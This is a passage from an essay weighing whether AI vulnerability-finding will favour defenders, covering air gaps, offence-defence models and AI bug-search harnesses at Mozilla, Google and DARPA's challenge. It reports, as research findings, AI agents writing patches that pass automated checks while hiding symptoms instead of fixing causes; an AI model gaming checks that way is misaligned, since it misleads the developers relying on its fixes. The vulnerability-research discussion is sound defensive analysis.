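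Sloan admits that air gaps can fail, citing the attack on Iran's centrifuges. Researchers discovered the malware used in the attack, Stuxnet, in 2010, and most of them attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant. (Sloan names Fordo, which is a different plant.) The centrifuges' control computers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet travelled on USB sticks. It used several zero-days in Windows, one of which let it run as soon as somebody viewed the stick's contents. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

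If Microsoft had found those bugs first, Stuxnet's makers would have lost some of their best ways of crossing the air gap. An air gap is no substitute for removing bugs, because data still has to get in somehow and the software that reads it can be vulnerable. Removing the bugs wouldn't have been enough either, because the attackers had also stolen digital certificates that made parts of the malware look as if they came from legitimate companies. Before Stuxnet, according to Danzig's slides, someone had also tampered with frequency converters that Iran bought, which an air gap does nothing to prevent. Still, Stuxnet was the work of two governments. Few other attackers could have done any of this, and the air gap would have stopped an ordinary criminal.

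People often cite the shipping company Maersk as a case where being offline worked. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that spread partly through EternalBlue, wiped computers across the company within hours. Maersk had about 150 servers that kept the records of who could use its network. They constantly copied one another, so the company thought of them as backups. NotPetya destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees flew it to Britain, and Maersk used it to rebuild its network. Andy Greenberg reported the story in *Wired* in 2018.

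This illustrates Geer's point about spare copies well. It is weaker evidence for disconnecting systems, because the server in Ghana was offline by luck and was no use for running a shipping company while offline. Maersk could have got the same benefit from a backup that it kept unplugged, which would have cost far less than taking the ports and ships off the network.

Full disconnection can have major drawbacks, including for security. A machine that can't be reached over a network doesn't receive patches. Geer (2014) saw no easy solution for small computers built into other equipment. Their owners need remote access to fix flaws discovered later, because there are too many machines to visit, but a skilled attacker will target that access. He suggested that machines without remote access should stop working by a fixed date, and that machines with it should be able to refuse a command.

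It is also hard to keep computers disconnected when connecting them would be useful. In a later episode of *Battlestar Galactica*, the crew need to find the rest of their fleet. The calculation would take 12 hours on separate computers and 10 minutes on linked ones. They link the computers, and a Cylon virus gets in and nearly kills everyone some weeks later, according to Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Computer History*. Real organisations often face less dramatic versions of this choice. Geer adds that a long quiet period makes people feel safe, so they come to depend on the connected system even more.

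For this reason few of the pessimists want to disconnect everything. The security officers who spoke to Libicki and colleagues thought that air gaps could be useful, and the study's model of a company's choices treats them as a last resort for especially sensitive parts of the network. Danzig wants critical systems to include analogue parts and human beings. Geer wants society to keep its manual and paper alternatives in working order, because they are already paid for and would be ruinously expensive to rebuild. Steffenson wants engineers to put the worst outcomes out of digital reach. In a city's water system, for example, they might fit a mechanical valve that opens at a certain pressure whatever the computer commands. A hacker could still turn off the pumps, but he couldn't burst the pipes. (Steffenson's laboratory developed the engineering method that he recommends, so he isn't a neutral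 judge of it, but the idea is sound.)

These measures would be worth having even if Buterin is right, because they limit the damage from stolen passwords and dishonest suppliers as well as from bugs.

### What would defeat the restricted claim

To refute the restricted claim, the pessimists would need evidence about critical components whose developers had made a serious effort to secure them. Hacked companies and the growing list of published vulnerabilities aren't enough, because the claim already allows that most software will remain vulnerable. The claim would be doubtful if developers searched small, important programs with the best tools, or proved parts of them correct, and attackers with comparable tools still repeatedly found usable vulnerabilities at a price that a government would pay. Attacks that relied on stolen passwords or uninstalled patches wouldn't count. The claim would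 also be doubtful if developers had to change critical programs so often that new vulnerabilities appeared faster than anyone could remove them.

A better argument for the pessimists might be that critical components can't be kept small. Geer stresses that dependence is transitive, so if the water supply needs electricity and the electricity company needs its billing software, the water supply needs the billing software too. The National Academies warn that a tiny flaw in a seemingly unimportant part can compromise a whole system if the system is badly designed. If every system that matters depends on millions of lines of ordinary code, protecting it means cleaning up all of that code, and the restricted claim becomes the universal one, which is false.

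This argument is hard to combine with advice to disconnect the critical parts, though. If engineers can isolate a pump controller well enough to unplug it, they have also made it a much smaller system to search for bugs or prove correct. Geer avoids this difficulty because he would rather keep a hand-operated pump that needs no software. Pessimists who still want a computer to run the pump would have to explain why its developers couldn't secure that one computer.

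## What a defence-favouring equilibrium is

A defence-favouring equilibrium is a lasting state in which breaking in takes more resources than it is worth when both sides use the best tools available to them. Buterin predicts that defenders will reach this state. If the developers try to secure that one computer and a year passes without a break-in, they may have reached it, or the attackers may have been busy elsewhere.

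"Worth" means worth to a particular attacker. A city's pump controller could be safe from criminals who hope to extort $50,000, but not from a hostile state that would pay $50 million to cut off the city's water. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) likewise treats the balance between attack and defence as dependent on the objective, the form of conflict and the opponents.

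### Quiet years and cheap bugs

An equilibrium has to last through new releases. Anderson explains in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his security textbook, that a product's quality stabilises if its developers remove old bugs as fast as they add new ones, though nothing guarantees that they will. The number of vulnerabilities could stabilise at five hundred, so a steady state needn't favour defence.

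A bad few years wouldn't refute Buterin either, since he expects attackers to do well at first. In the 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin also expects AI bug-finding to favour defence eventually, after a rough 2026 and 2027 in which many users install patches too late. The prediction is awkward to test because an optimist can answer every new breach by saying the transition isn't over.

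The number of attacks is a poor measure of the damage they do. Attacks can become more common while defence improves, if AI lets people make a million attempts that nearly all fail. Attacks can also be rare when software is vulnerable. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Chauvin notes that it added about 240 in 2025, when around 4,000 new vulnerabilities were rated "critical". He attributes the difference mostly to attackers' lack of time, though the list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and some critical bugs may be hard to exploit. If he is right, much of the software with these bugs was safe because skilled attackers were scarce, and an AI that writes exploits could make it unsafe without any change to the code.

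A program in equilibrium may still contain bugs. Suppose the pump controller has one vulnerability, which would cost an attacker $3 million to find and exploit, and breaking in is worth $1 million to him. He has no reason to look for it. If better AI cuts the cost to $300,000, he has a reason to look, unless the developers have used the same AI to find the bug first. This is why the definition assumes that both sides have the best tools they can get.

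The universal claim requires every program to be free of bugs, while the restricted claim requires only that critical components have no vulnerability worth an attacker's money, even as tools improve. If the attacker is a state that would pay almost anything, any vulnerability it can find is worth finding, so developers would have to remove practically all of them. Even perfect code would not produce a defence-favouring equilibrium if an attacker could steal the controller's password for $100.

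### Paddy and Brian

Anderson used a numerical example to support his comparison with the Wild West. He supposed that Windows 2000 had a million bugs and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Someone testing at random would then find some bug about every 1,000 hours.

Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he tests for only 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

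Anderson mistakenly writes that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. At one bug per 1,000 hours, 10 million hours yield 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so Brian's chance of having found Paddy's is 1%. The *System Evaluation and Assurance* chapter retells the story with an attacker named Ahmed and gives the correct figures.

The slip made Brian's position look better than it was. Anderson expected him to find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. But Brian does only 100 million hours of testing in ten years, and if a bug takes a billion hours to find on average, his chance of having found it by then is 1 − *e*^−0.1, or about 10%. He does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy and still loses. To find 99% of the bugs within a year, he would need about 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 2.3 million people working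 full time.

Anderson considered three ways out:

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs 100 volunteers to find one a year, which is still far less work than Brian's.
- One fix may remove many bugs. If half of them are of a single type, a better compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might eliminate that half at once.
- The security-critical part of the system may be small enough for Brian to find all its bugs.

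The last of these is close to the restricted claim. If the critical part had ten bugs, each as hard to find as the others, Paddy would need 100 million hours to find one, or 100,000 years at his usual pace. A real component might have an easy one among them, though. Anderson doubted that companies would build such a system soon, because it would make life harder for application developers.

Anderson also assumed that both men search slowly. If a new tool made them both 100 times faster, and Microsoft fixed everything Brian reported, Paddy would find 100 bugs in a year. Brian would have a 63% chance of having found each of them, so Paddy would be left with about 37, far more than before. If the tool made them 1,000 times faster, Paddy would find about 1,000 bugs, but he would have less than a 5% chance of being left with even one. So the tool can help or hurt the attacker, depending on how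 fast it is. The defender also benefits only if the bugs are fixed, and in Anderson's story Microsoft stopped reading Brian's reports long ago.

### The coverage model

A simpler calculation leaves out the hours and uses coverage, the share of a program's vulnerabilities that one side has found. Suppose a program has *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker has found a share *a* of them and the developers have found and fixed a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, so that the attacker's finds are no more likely than any others to be among the developers', the attacker keeps

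*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*).

For a program with 1,000 vulnerabilities and equal coverage on both sides, the results are:

| Coverage on each side | Vulnerabilities the attacker keeps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

When both sides find very little, the developers rarely happen on the attacker's bugs. As both improve, the attacker's collection grows faster than the developers can shrink it, until each side covers half. After that the attacker has fewer new bugs left to find, and the developers keep removing the ones he has. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers first and defenders later. (Unequal tools move the turning point.)

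The attacker does as well when both sides find 99% of the vulnerabilities as when both find 1%, so developers may have to improve enormously just to get back to where they started. Even at 99.9%, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one vulnerability that the developers missed, and one may be enough. A small component is much easier to protect. If it has two vulnerabilities and both sides find 99%, the attacker is left with 0.02 on average, and with none 98 times out of 100.

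Real searches may not be independent. If both sides run the same AI model in the same way, they may find nearly the same bugs. If they found exactly the same bugs, the attacker would have none that the developers had missed. When each side independently finds 90% of all bugs, the developers find 90% of the attacker's 900 bugs, which leaves him with 90. If overlap raises that share to 95%, he is left with 45.

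Attackers will try to avoid finding the same vulnerabilities as developers. Chauvin observes that they look in parts of a program that nobody has fuzzed, and that Google's OSS-Fuzz publishes reports that help them find these parts. He also expects two searches of the same code with the same AI model to overlap a good deal. But avoiding overlap gains an attacker little once developers have found nearly everything. If each side finds 50% of 1,000 vulnerabilities, an attacker who perfectly avoids overlap has 500 that the developers missed, compared with 250 if the searches are independent. If each side finds 90%, the attacker has at most 100 that the developers missed, compared with 90 if the searches are independent.

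Timing matters more. The formula counts a vulnerability as harmless if the developers find it, which is reasonable if they search before release. Suppose instead that both sides start searching on release day, at the same speed, and each eventually finds 99% of the 1,000 vulnerabilities. About 980 are found by both, and the attacker finds about half of these first. He also finds about ten that the developers never do, so he has about 500 vulnerabilities that he can use for at least a while. If the developers had done the same search before release, he would have had 9.9. Faster tools would shorten the time he can use each one, but if both sides start together, he will still find about half of them first, however good the tools get.

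Chauvin describes the same progression in words. Until recently, he writes, both sides were doing "sparse sampling": each examined a small part of a huge amount of software, and they seldom found the same bugs. Fuzzing didn't change this much, because people have to set it up separately for each piece of code. AI is easier to apply broadly, so it moves the search towards "dense sampling", and in the limit attackers have no zero-days left. He expects the effect to be stronger once developers search new code before releasing it. Chauvin thinks one model has already found most of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed, but his long-run argument doesn't depend on that estimate.

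### Why the curve turns

Garfinkel and Dafoe reached the same result seven years earlier, when they were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. In their model *A* is the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, measured so that one unit finds one vulnerability on average. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

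If neither side has found everything, *A*/*N* and *D*/*N* are the two coverages, and the formula is the same as before. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the period, and that each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until none are left. The third assumption favours developers, because it makes the last vulnerability as easy to find as the first. Brian, by contrast, must search longer for each new bug as he finds more of them. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also tried versions in which extra effort brings diminishing returns and in which the discoveries are correlated. The pattern held, and correlation helped the defender.

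They found a similar pattern in ground invasions. A small army can't guard its whole border, so an invader concentrates troops at a gap. In 1940, France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, apparently in part because of cost, and the German plan exploited that gap. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually man the whole line, while the invader can usefully pack only so many troops into one spot.

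Garfinkel and Dafoe call this point saturation, and not every contest reaches it. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and nine in ten hit their target. If ten missiles are fired, one gets through, and if a thousand are fired, a hundred get through. Doubling both sides' weapons always helps the attacker here, because it doubles the number of missiles that get through. Software is more like the border than the ship if developers can eventually cover all of it. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about national security, describes the same shift from favouring attackers to favouring defenders in software. It predicts that the defender will "eventually discover every vulnerability that can be discovered", which follows if the number of vulnerabilities is fixed.

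### When better tools cancel out

These models also treat all vulnerabilities as equally hard to find, but real ones range from obvious to nearly undiscoverable. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* analyses the case where difficulty varies widely. After testers have searched for *t* hours and fixed what they found, most of the easy bugs are gone. The chance of finding another in the next hour is then about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code, so ten times as much testing cuts that chance to about a tenth.

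Suppose both sides get a tool that searches ten times faster. The attacker does ten hours' work in one, but the developers have used the tool too, so the next bug takes ten times as much work to find. The attacker therefore finds bugs at the same rate as before. Anderson used this result to argue that publishing a program's source code, which makes searching easier for everyone, needn't favour either side.

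The number of bugs an attacker finds still depends on how long each side searches. If the developers have searched for *t* hours, an attacker who searches for *s* hours will find *K* × ln(1 + *s*/*t*) bugs on average, which is the falling rate added up over his search. If *K* is 100, he can expect 69 bugs if he searches as long as the developers did, and one if they searched 100 times longer than he does. A faster tool changes neither number as long as both sides have it, so developers who want to do better have to search for longer.

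This result assumes that a program has many independent bugs, which people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson knew that reality differs, and he cites a study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. The result also stops applying when the harder bugs run out. Defence could therefore still win eventually, but there could be a long period before then in which better tools don't change who is winning.

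### The case for a lasting asymmetry

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) offers a less hopeful model of a company's whole network. It calls the attackers' advantage "structural" rather than a result of bad tools or lazy staff. An attacker picks a few promising targets, while the defenders must look after every system they have inherited, including ones they would rather switch off.

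In this model an attacker needs only one path to succeed, but he must get past every layer of defence on that path. If a path has three independent layers and he has a 10% chance of getting past each, his chance on that path is 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The attacker's overall chance therefore falls as layers are added and rises as paths are added. The Cloud Security Alliance stresses that its numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

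One of its examples compares two ways of stealing a company's data. A direct attack on the database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Tricking a developer with a fake email and using the passwords saved in the developer's browser has a 0.045% chance. Removing every bug from the database would therefore leave the total risk practically unchanged. Part of the disagreement with Garfinkel and Dafoe is about scope, since their model covers only undiscovered vulnerabilities.

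But having many paths gives attackers a lasting advantage only if new paths and flaws keep appearing. Otherwise, defenders could cut an attacker's chance of success on each of the 100 paths to one in a million, and the total chance would fall to 0.01%. The Cloud Security Alliance assumes that new ones do keep appearing, because companies add systems faster than they add people to protect them. It calculates that the number of exploitable vulnerabilities settles at the number that arrive each month divided by the fraction of open ones that defenders fix each month. A company that gains 100 a month and fixes a fifth of the open ones will settle at 500.

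The two models differ in whether the supply of vulnerabilities is fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe hold it fixed while both sides search, so defenders can eventually find every vulnerability, whereas *Core Collapse* assumes that new ones keep appearing, so defenders can't. Neither paper treats its assumption as always true. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence would win decisively if defenders could find most vulnerabilities faster than new ones appeared. The Cloud Security Alliance expects AI checks during development to reduce the number of new flaws.

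New code can cancel out a large improvement in bug-finding tools. Suppose AI raises the share of vulnerabilities each side finds from 90% to 99%, but developers also write ten times as much code, with ten times as many vulnerabilities. The attacker used to find 90 vulnerabilities that developers had missed, out of 1,000 in total, and now finds 99, out of 10,000. This could well happen in ordinary software if Buterin is right that developers will use AI to write much more of it.

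New flaws are less of a problem in a small component that rarely changes. In the *Core Collapse* formula, the average number of open vulnerabilities never reaches zero while new ones arrive, but it can be far below one. Suppose the pump controller gains one exploitable vulnerability every ten years on average, and its developers take six months on average to find and fix it. The average number open is then 0.05, so the controller has none about 95% of the time. A determined state might still wait for the other 5%, which the developers could reduce by searching more often or changing the code less.

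## How AI systems search code for vulnerabilities

Developers can search their code more often only if each search takes little expert time. Mozilla has reduced the expert time needed to search Firefox by giving much of the work to an AI model. The model reads the code, identifies a possible bug, and runs a test to check whether it is real.

### From a file to a fix

The model works inside a harness, software that lets it read code, run tests and check whether suspected bugs are real. Mozilla built its harness on top of its fuzzing system. The engineers first watched a few runs on screen so they could improve the instructions. They then ran many at once on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file.

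If they searched Anna's picture library in this way, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The engineers choose a file, such as the one that reads captions. At Mozilla they rely on a mix of human judgement and automated signals.
2. The harness tells the model that "there is a bug in this part of the code" and asks for a test case that triggers it.
3. The model reads the file, notices that nothing limits the caption's length, and writes a picture file with an overlong caption.
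4. The harness opens the picture while a second tool watches for memory errors. If the tool reports one, the harness keeps the finding. Otherwise the model tries something else or gives up.
5. The team discards findings that duplicate known bugs and ranks the rest by severity.
6. A developer writes a patch, a colleague reviews it, and the project ships it in an update.

The harness gives the model a prompt stating that there is a bug, whether or not there is one, so the model's answers have to be checked. In an earlier search of Firefox, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, or about one for every 50 files.

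When the model looks for a way to escape Firefox's sandbox, Mozilla makes an exception to its rules and lets the model rewrite the code that runs inside the sandbox, because an attacker who had taken over the sandboxed process could do the same. The model may not change code outside the sandbox.

Other projects can reuse a harness, but each has to build the later steps around its own way of tracking and releasing fixes. Once those steps exist, changing the model is easy. Mozilla found that a better model identified more bugs, wrote better test cases, and explained the problems more clearly.

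### Why a working test matters

Until early 2026, open-source developers mostly regarded AI bug reports as junk. Anyone could generate a plausible report in seconds, and a developer then had to work out whether it was true. In its own experiments, Mozilla had asked older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but they also raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale.

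Suppose a model flags 1,000 possible bugs in a program and 20 of them are real. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an account of similar work on the Chrome browser, an engineer used to need 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer, to assess one report. At 20 minutes each, assessing all 1,000 would take about 333 hours. If the model has to demonstrate each bug first, perhaps 18 real bugs and 2 harmless crashes will remain, which an engineer could assess in less than seven hours.

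In this example, the test requirement also discards two real bugs. Some vulnerabilities are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, so a harness that requires a test case will drop them.

It will also drop bugs that its tools can't recognise. A memory error is wrong in any program, but nothing crashes when an online shop shows one customer another customer's invoices. Somebody has to write at least part of a specification, telling the model who may see which invoices. Google encourages Chrome's developers to add files explaining which parts of the browser should trust which, and a separate AI "critic" agent reads them.

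Tests solve the problem of false reports for developers who run their own harness, but outsiders can still submit reports they haven't tested. By March 2026, Chrome's developers had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Google now uses an automated system that removes spam and duplicates, looks for a test case and tries to reproduce the bug before a developer sees the report.

### A test with planted bugs

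Mozilla can't count the bugs its search misses. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, avoided this problem by planting bugs. In its final in August 2025, AI systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 63 planted vulnerabilities. The organisers modelled most of them on past bugs but wrote them afresh, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised answers.

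A system scored points for an input that triggered a bug and more points for a patch that fixed it. It could also score by judging whether a warning from a static analysis tool was correct. Wrong submissions reduced its score. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

The teams found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the vulnerabilities and patched 25%.

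The 86% is the combined result of all seven systems, and developers are unlikely to run all seven. The systems that finished second and third both stopped working partway through, and another produced over 1,200 inputs for the same bug before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

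In the coverage model, if developers and attackers each independently find 86% of a program's 1,000 vulnerabilities, attackers would still have about 120 that the developers missed. Today's models are much better than those of 2025, so they would probably find more of the planted bugs. But planted bugs may be easier to find than bugs that real developers have overlooked for years.

DARPA's announcement gives an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one successful submission, and a single bug could produce several. The seven teams spent a total of about $359,000, including $82,000 on AI models. That comes to about $5,000 for each different bug, counting both the planted bugs and the 18 real vulnerabilities that DARPA had counted at the time. A single team would have cost less, since all seven paid to search the same code,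 but it would have found fewer bugs.

The finalists then competed for bonuses by searching other important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Fuzzing, static analysis and AI

To see how much AI had added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the contest's programs. It found 34 of the 63 planted bugs: 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. C programs have many memory errors like Anna's, which crash the program, while the Java programs often needed more carefully structured input.

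The teams' systems found 22 bugs that the fuzzer couldn't. Some required a file in a format too complicated to produce by random changes, such as a PDF with a form embedded in it. Others required input that matched a pattern or decompressed correctly before it could reach the bug. A fuzzer seldom produces such input even in millions of guesses, but a model can read the code and work out what input the code requires.

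The fuzzer was much cheaper. It used 8,906 hours of processor time, which would cost around $450 at an assumed five cents an hour. But the comparison favors the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on the parts of each program they knew were vulnerable, using starting points that people had already written. Writing those for a new program takes skilled work, and nobody did enough of it for GStreamer.

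Static analysis uses even fewer resources, but somebody has to check the warnings, and AI can help with that too. The contest included 13 static-analysis warnings, five of them false. The two systems that relied most successfully on a model's judgement classified 10 and 9 of the 13 correctly, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to justify discarding a warning without checking it.

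The AI search found many bugs in Firefox, even after decades of checking with all these methods. One was a mistake in how the browser counts the rows of a table. A tiny test case triggers the bug, yet fuzzers had missed it for years. Sandbox escapes are also notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, and AI gives Mozilla far better coverage of them.

Developers still use fuzzing. Fuzzing and other older techniques found about 37 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026. Google still finds fuzzing especially good at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of a program interact or when someone combines seemingly unrelated operations. AI can find such bugs too, including a 15-year-old one at Mozilla that depended on several unusual conditions in distant parts of Firefox. But a fuzzer tries combinations that no one reading the code would think of, so the two methods probably miss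 different bugs.

An AI search can also give different results each time, so Google runs it over the same code repeatedly. If each run had a 70% chance of finding a particular bug, and the runs were independent, three runs would find it 97% of the time. Repetition helps less when the model fails for the same reason every time. Two of the bugs that every system in the contest missed required the model to do encryption or similar calculations, which it kept getting wrong. A model with a tool to do the calculations might have found them.

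Bugs can hide other bugs. One Java program had a bug that made it hang on a certain input, which kept stopping the search before it could reach two deeper bugs. No team tried fixing the first bug and searching again, as developers would.

### Searching each change

AI could find and repair vulnerabilities before software is released. In October 2025, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron speculated in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that this could become a standard stage of software development, which they called "continuous discovery/continuous repair." By May 2026, Google was doing something close to this for Chrome.

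If Anna's project did the same, the harness would examine perhaps a hundred new lines instead of the whole library, and Anna would still remember why she wrote them. She would also fix the bug before release, so she wouldn't have to publish a patch that shows attackers where to look.

The contest gives some evidence that small changes are easier to search. In about two thirds of its tasks, the systems received a recent change and had to look for bugs in it. The changes that contained planted bugs were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. These tasks contained 30 of the 63 planted bugs, but 15 of the 22 that AI found and the fuzzer couldn't. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a change shows roughly where to look.

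But a change can also make old code vulnerable. Suppose one function in Anna's library rejects captions longer than 256 characters, and another copies them into a space of that size without checking their length. The library is safe until somebody raises the limit in the first function to 1,000. The new line looks harmless, but a longer caption can now overflow the space in the second function, which nobody has touched. So the harness has to examine the code that depends on a change as well as the change itself.

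Google uses AI in Chrome's automatic checks partly to catch cases like this. It also found that occasional scans of the whole program couldn't keep up with the number of changes. Two of its AI tools, Big Sleep and CodeMender, now run every 24 hours on all the changes developers have made. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them critical. Other models scan changes around the time developers submit them and suggest safer ways to write risky code.

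This is the best evidence so far that the method works on a large program outside a contest. It is incomplete because Google doesn't report how many vulnerabilities the scan missed, how often it raised false alarms or how much each change cost. Catching 20 vulnerabilities would be impressive if developers had introduced 21 that month, but much less so if they had introduced 200. Google's customers have also been able to try CodeMender on their own code since July (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*).

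In May, Mozilla was planning to scan patches and expected this to work at least as well as scanning files. It may have started scanning patches by now. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) reported in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was still using the most capable AI models to find and fix bugs, but they didn't mention patch scanning.

False alarms matter more when the search runs on every change. Suppose a project receives 400 changes a day and four of them contain a vulnerability. A scanner that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 23 alarms a day, of which about 20 are false. Developers would soon ignore it. If requiring a working test cuts the false alarm rate to 0.5%, only about two alarms a day will be false.

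Linux developers have argued about Sashiko, an open-source system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A team at Google built it to look for bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026, *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*). Andrew Morton wanted to make its reviews compulsory for changes to the kernel's memory management, and cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes and others thought it was too noisy. Stoakes objected that the 60% counts whole reviews rather than comments (bexelbie, 2026, *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?*). If ten reviews contain five comments each, and six of the reviews identify one real bug each, the hit rate is 60%, but only 6 of the 50 comments identify a real bug.

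Even so, the other comments may be worth reading. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a kernel developer who posts as pbonzini (2026) wrote that most colleagues he had spoken to found the rate of false alarms acceptable. He noted that human reviewers also raise points that turn out to be wrong, and that people call those points questions. He also wrote that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own sets of changes, including a few small bugs.

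### Automatic fixes

AI now writes patches too. For most vulnerabilities in Chrome, one agent proposes several fixes, and a critic agent picks the best and sends it back for improvement. Other agents then write tests for the fix before a developer reviews it. Google estimates that the test-writing alone can save weeks of a developer's time. AI-written fixes are also common in Linux, where one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to the November 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

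Confirming that a patch is correct is harder than confirming that a bug is real, because a patch can stop a crash without removing its cause. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the planted bugs and inputs that triggered them. For 53 of the 63 bugs, Anthropic's Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check: the program built, the input no longer triggered the bug, and the existing tests still passed. Human reviewers then found that it had no correct patch for 20 of those 53 bugs. The other agent produced patches that passed the checks for 57 bugs, but had no correct patch for 26 of them.

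Some of these patches hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent often limited the number of repetitions instead of correcting the mistake that made the loop endless. Other patches blocked one route to the bug and left another open. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges, and another introduced a memory leak.

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models should do better. More checking also seems to help. One system in the contest fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and got all of its patches right, though it may have had easier bugs to fix. The top two systems got about 80% of their patches right, while two systems that submitted many bad patches for the same few problems got 32% and 23% right.

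Later research has found the same weakness. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested agents on programs with a built-in language model, through which harmful text can reach the rest of the program. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal behaviour, but not both. The most common failure was leaving part of the vulnerability open. Such programs may be unusually hard to fix, because the developer has to restrict what the model can do without making it useless.

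*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes an agent that found the right place to fix a bug in a spell checker, but irrelevant code led it to patch a nearby place instead. The paper also notes that researchers cannot reliably establish a bug's true cause, so it is hard to measure how often agents fix the cause.

A partial fix can be worse than no fix, because the project closes the bug report and publishes the patch, and an attacker who compares the old code with the new may notice what the patch missed. Developers therefore still need to review AI-written patches, and this review now costs more than running the AI. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the AI models for the two agents cost $341, and checking the agents' patches by hand took two person-weeks.

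## Whether the bugs in a program run out

Reviewing patches is slow, and it makes a program safer only if each fix noticeably reduces the number of bugs left for attackers to find. Premise 1 of Buterin's argument is that a strong enough search can leave a program without usable vulnerabilities. This is plausible for a program with ten such vulnerabilities but not for one with ten thousand.

### Sparse or dense

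Security researchers were arguing about whether a program's bugs run out long before AI could search code. In 2014 Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". Geer proposed buying every vulnerability on the market and publishing them all, on the assumption that they are fairly sparse. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones helps a lot. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes both men and argues that any modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

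There may well always be more vulnerabilities in a program, but it matters how hard the next one is to find. A program is much safer if finding its next vulnerability would take a team ten years than if it would take an expert an afternoon.

Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) proposed a third answer, that people can secure a particular program, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, by searching it intensively, because the vulnerabilities in any one program are sparse. But the world has so much code, and keeps adding more, that the total number of vulnerabilities never seems to fall. If this is right, the restricted claim could be true of a program that developers search hard, but the universal claim fails because of the other programs.

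### Whether software gets safer with age

If vulnerabilities are sparse, people should find fewer of them as a program gets older and its developers fix the ones already found. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a public database run by NIST. He took the programs with at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities and used their release dates to estimate when each vulnerability first reached users. This left him with 1,391 vulnerabilities.

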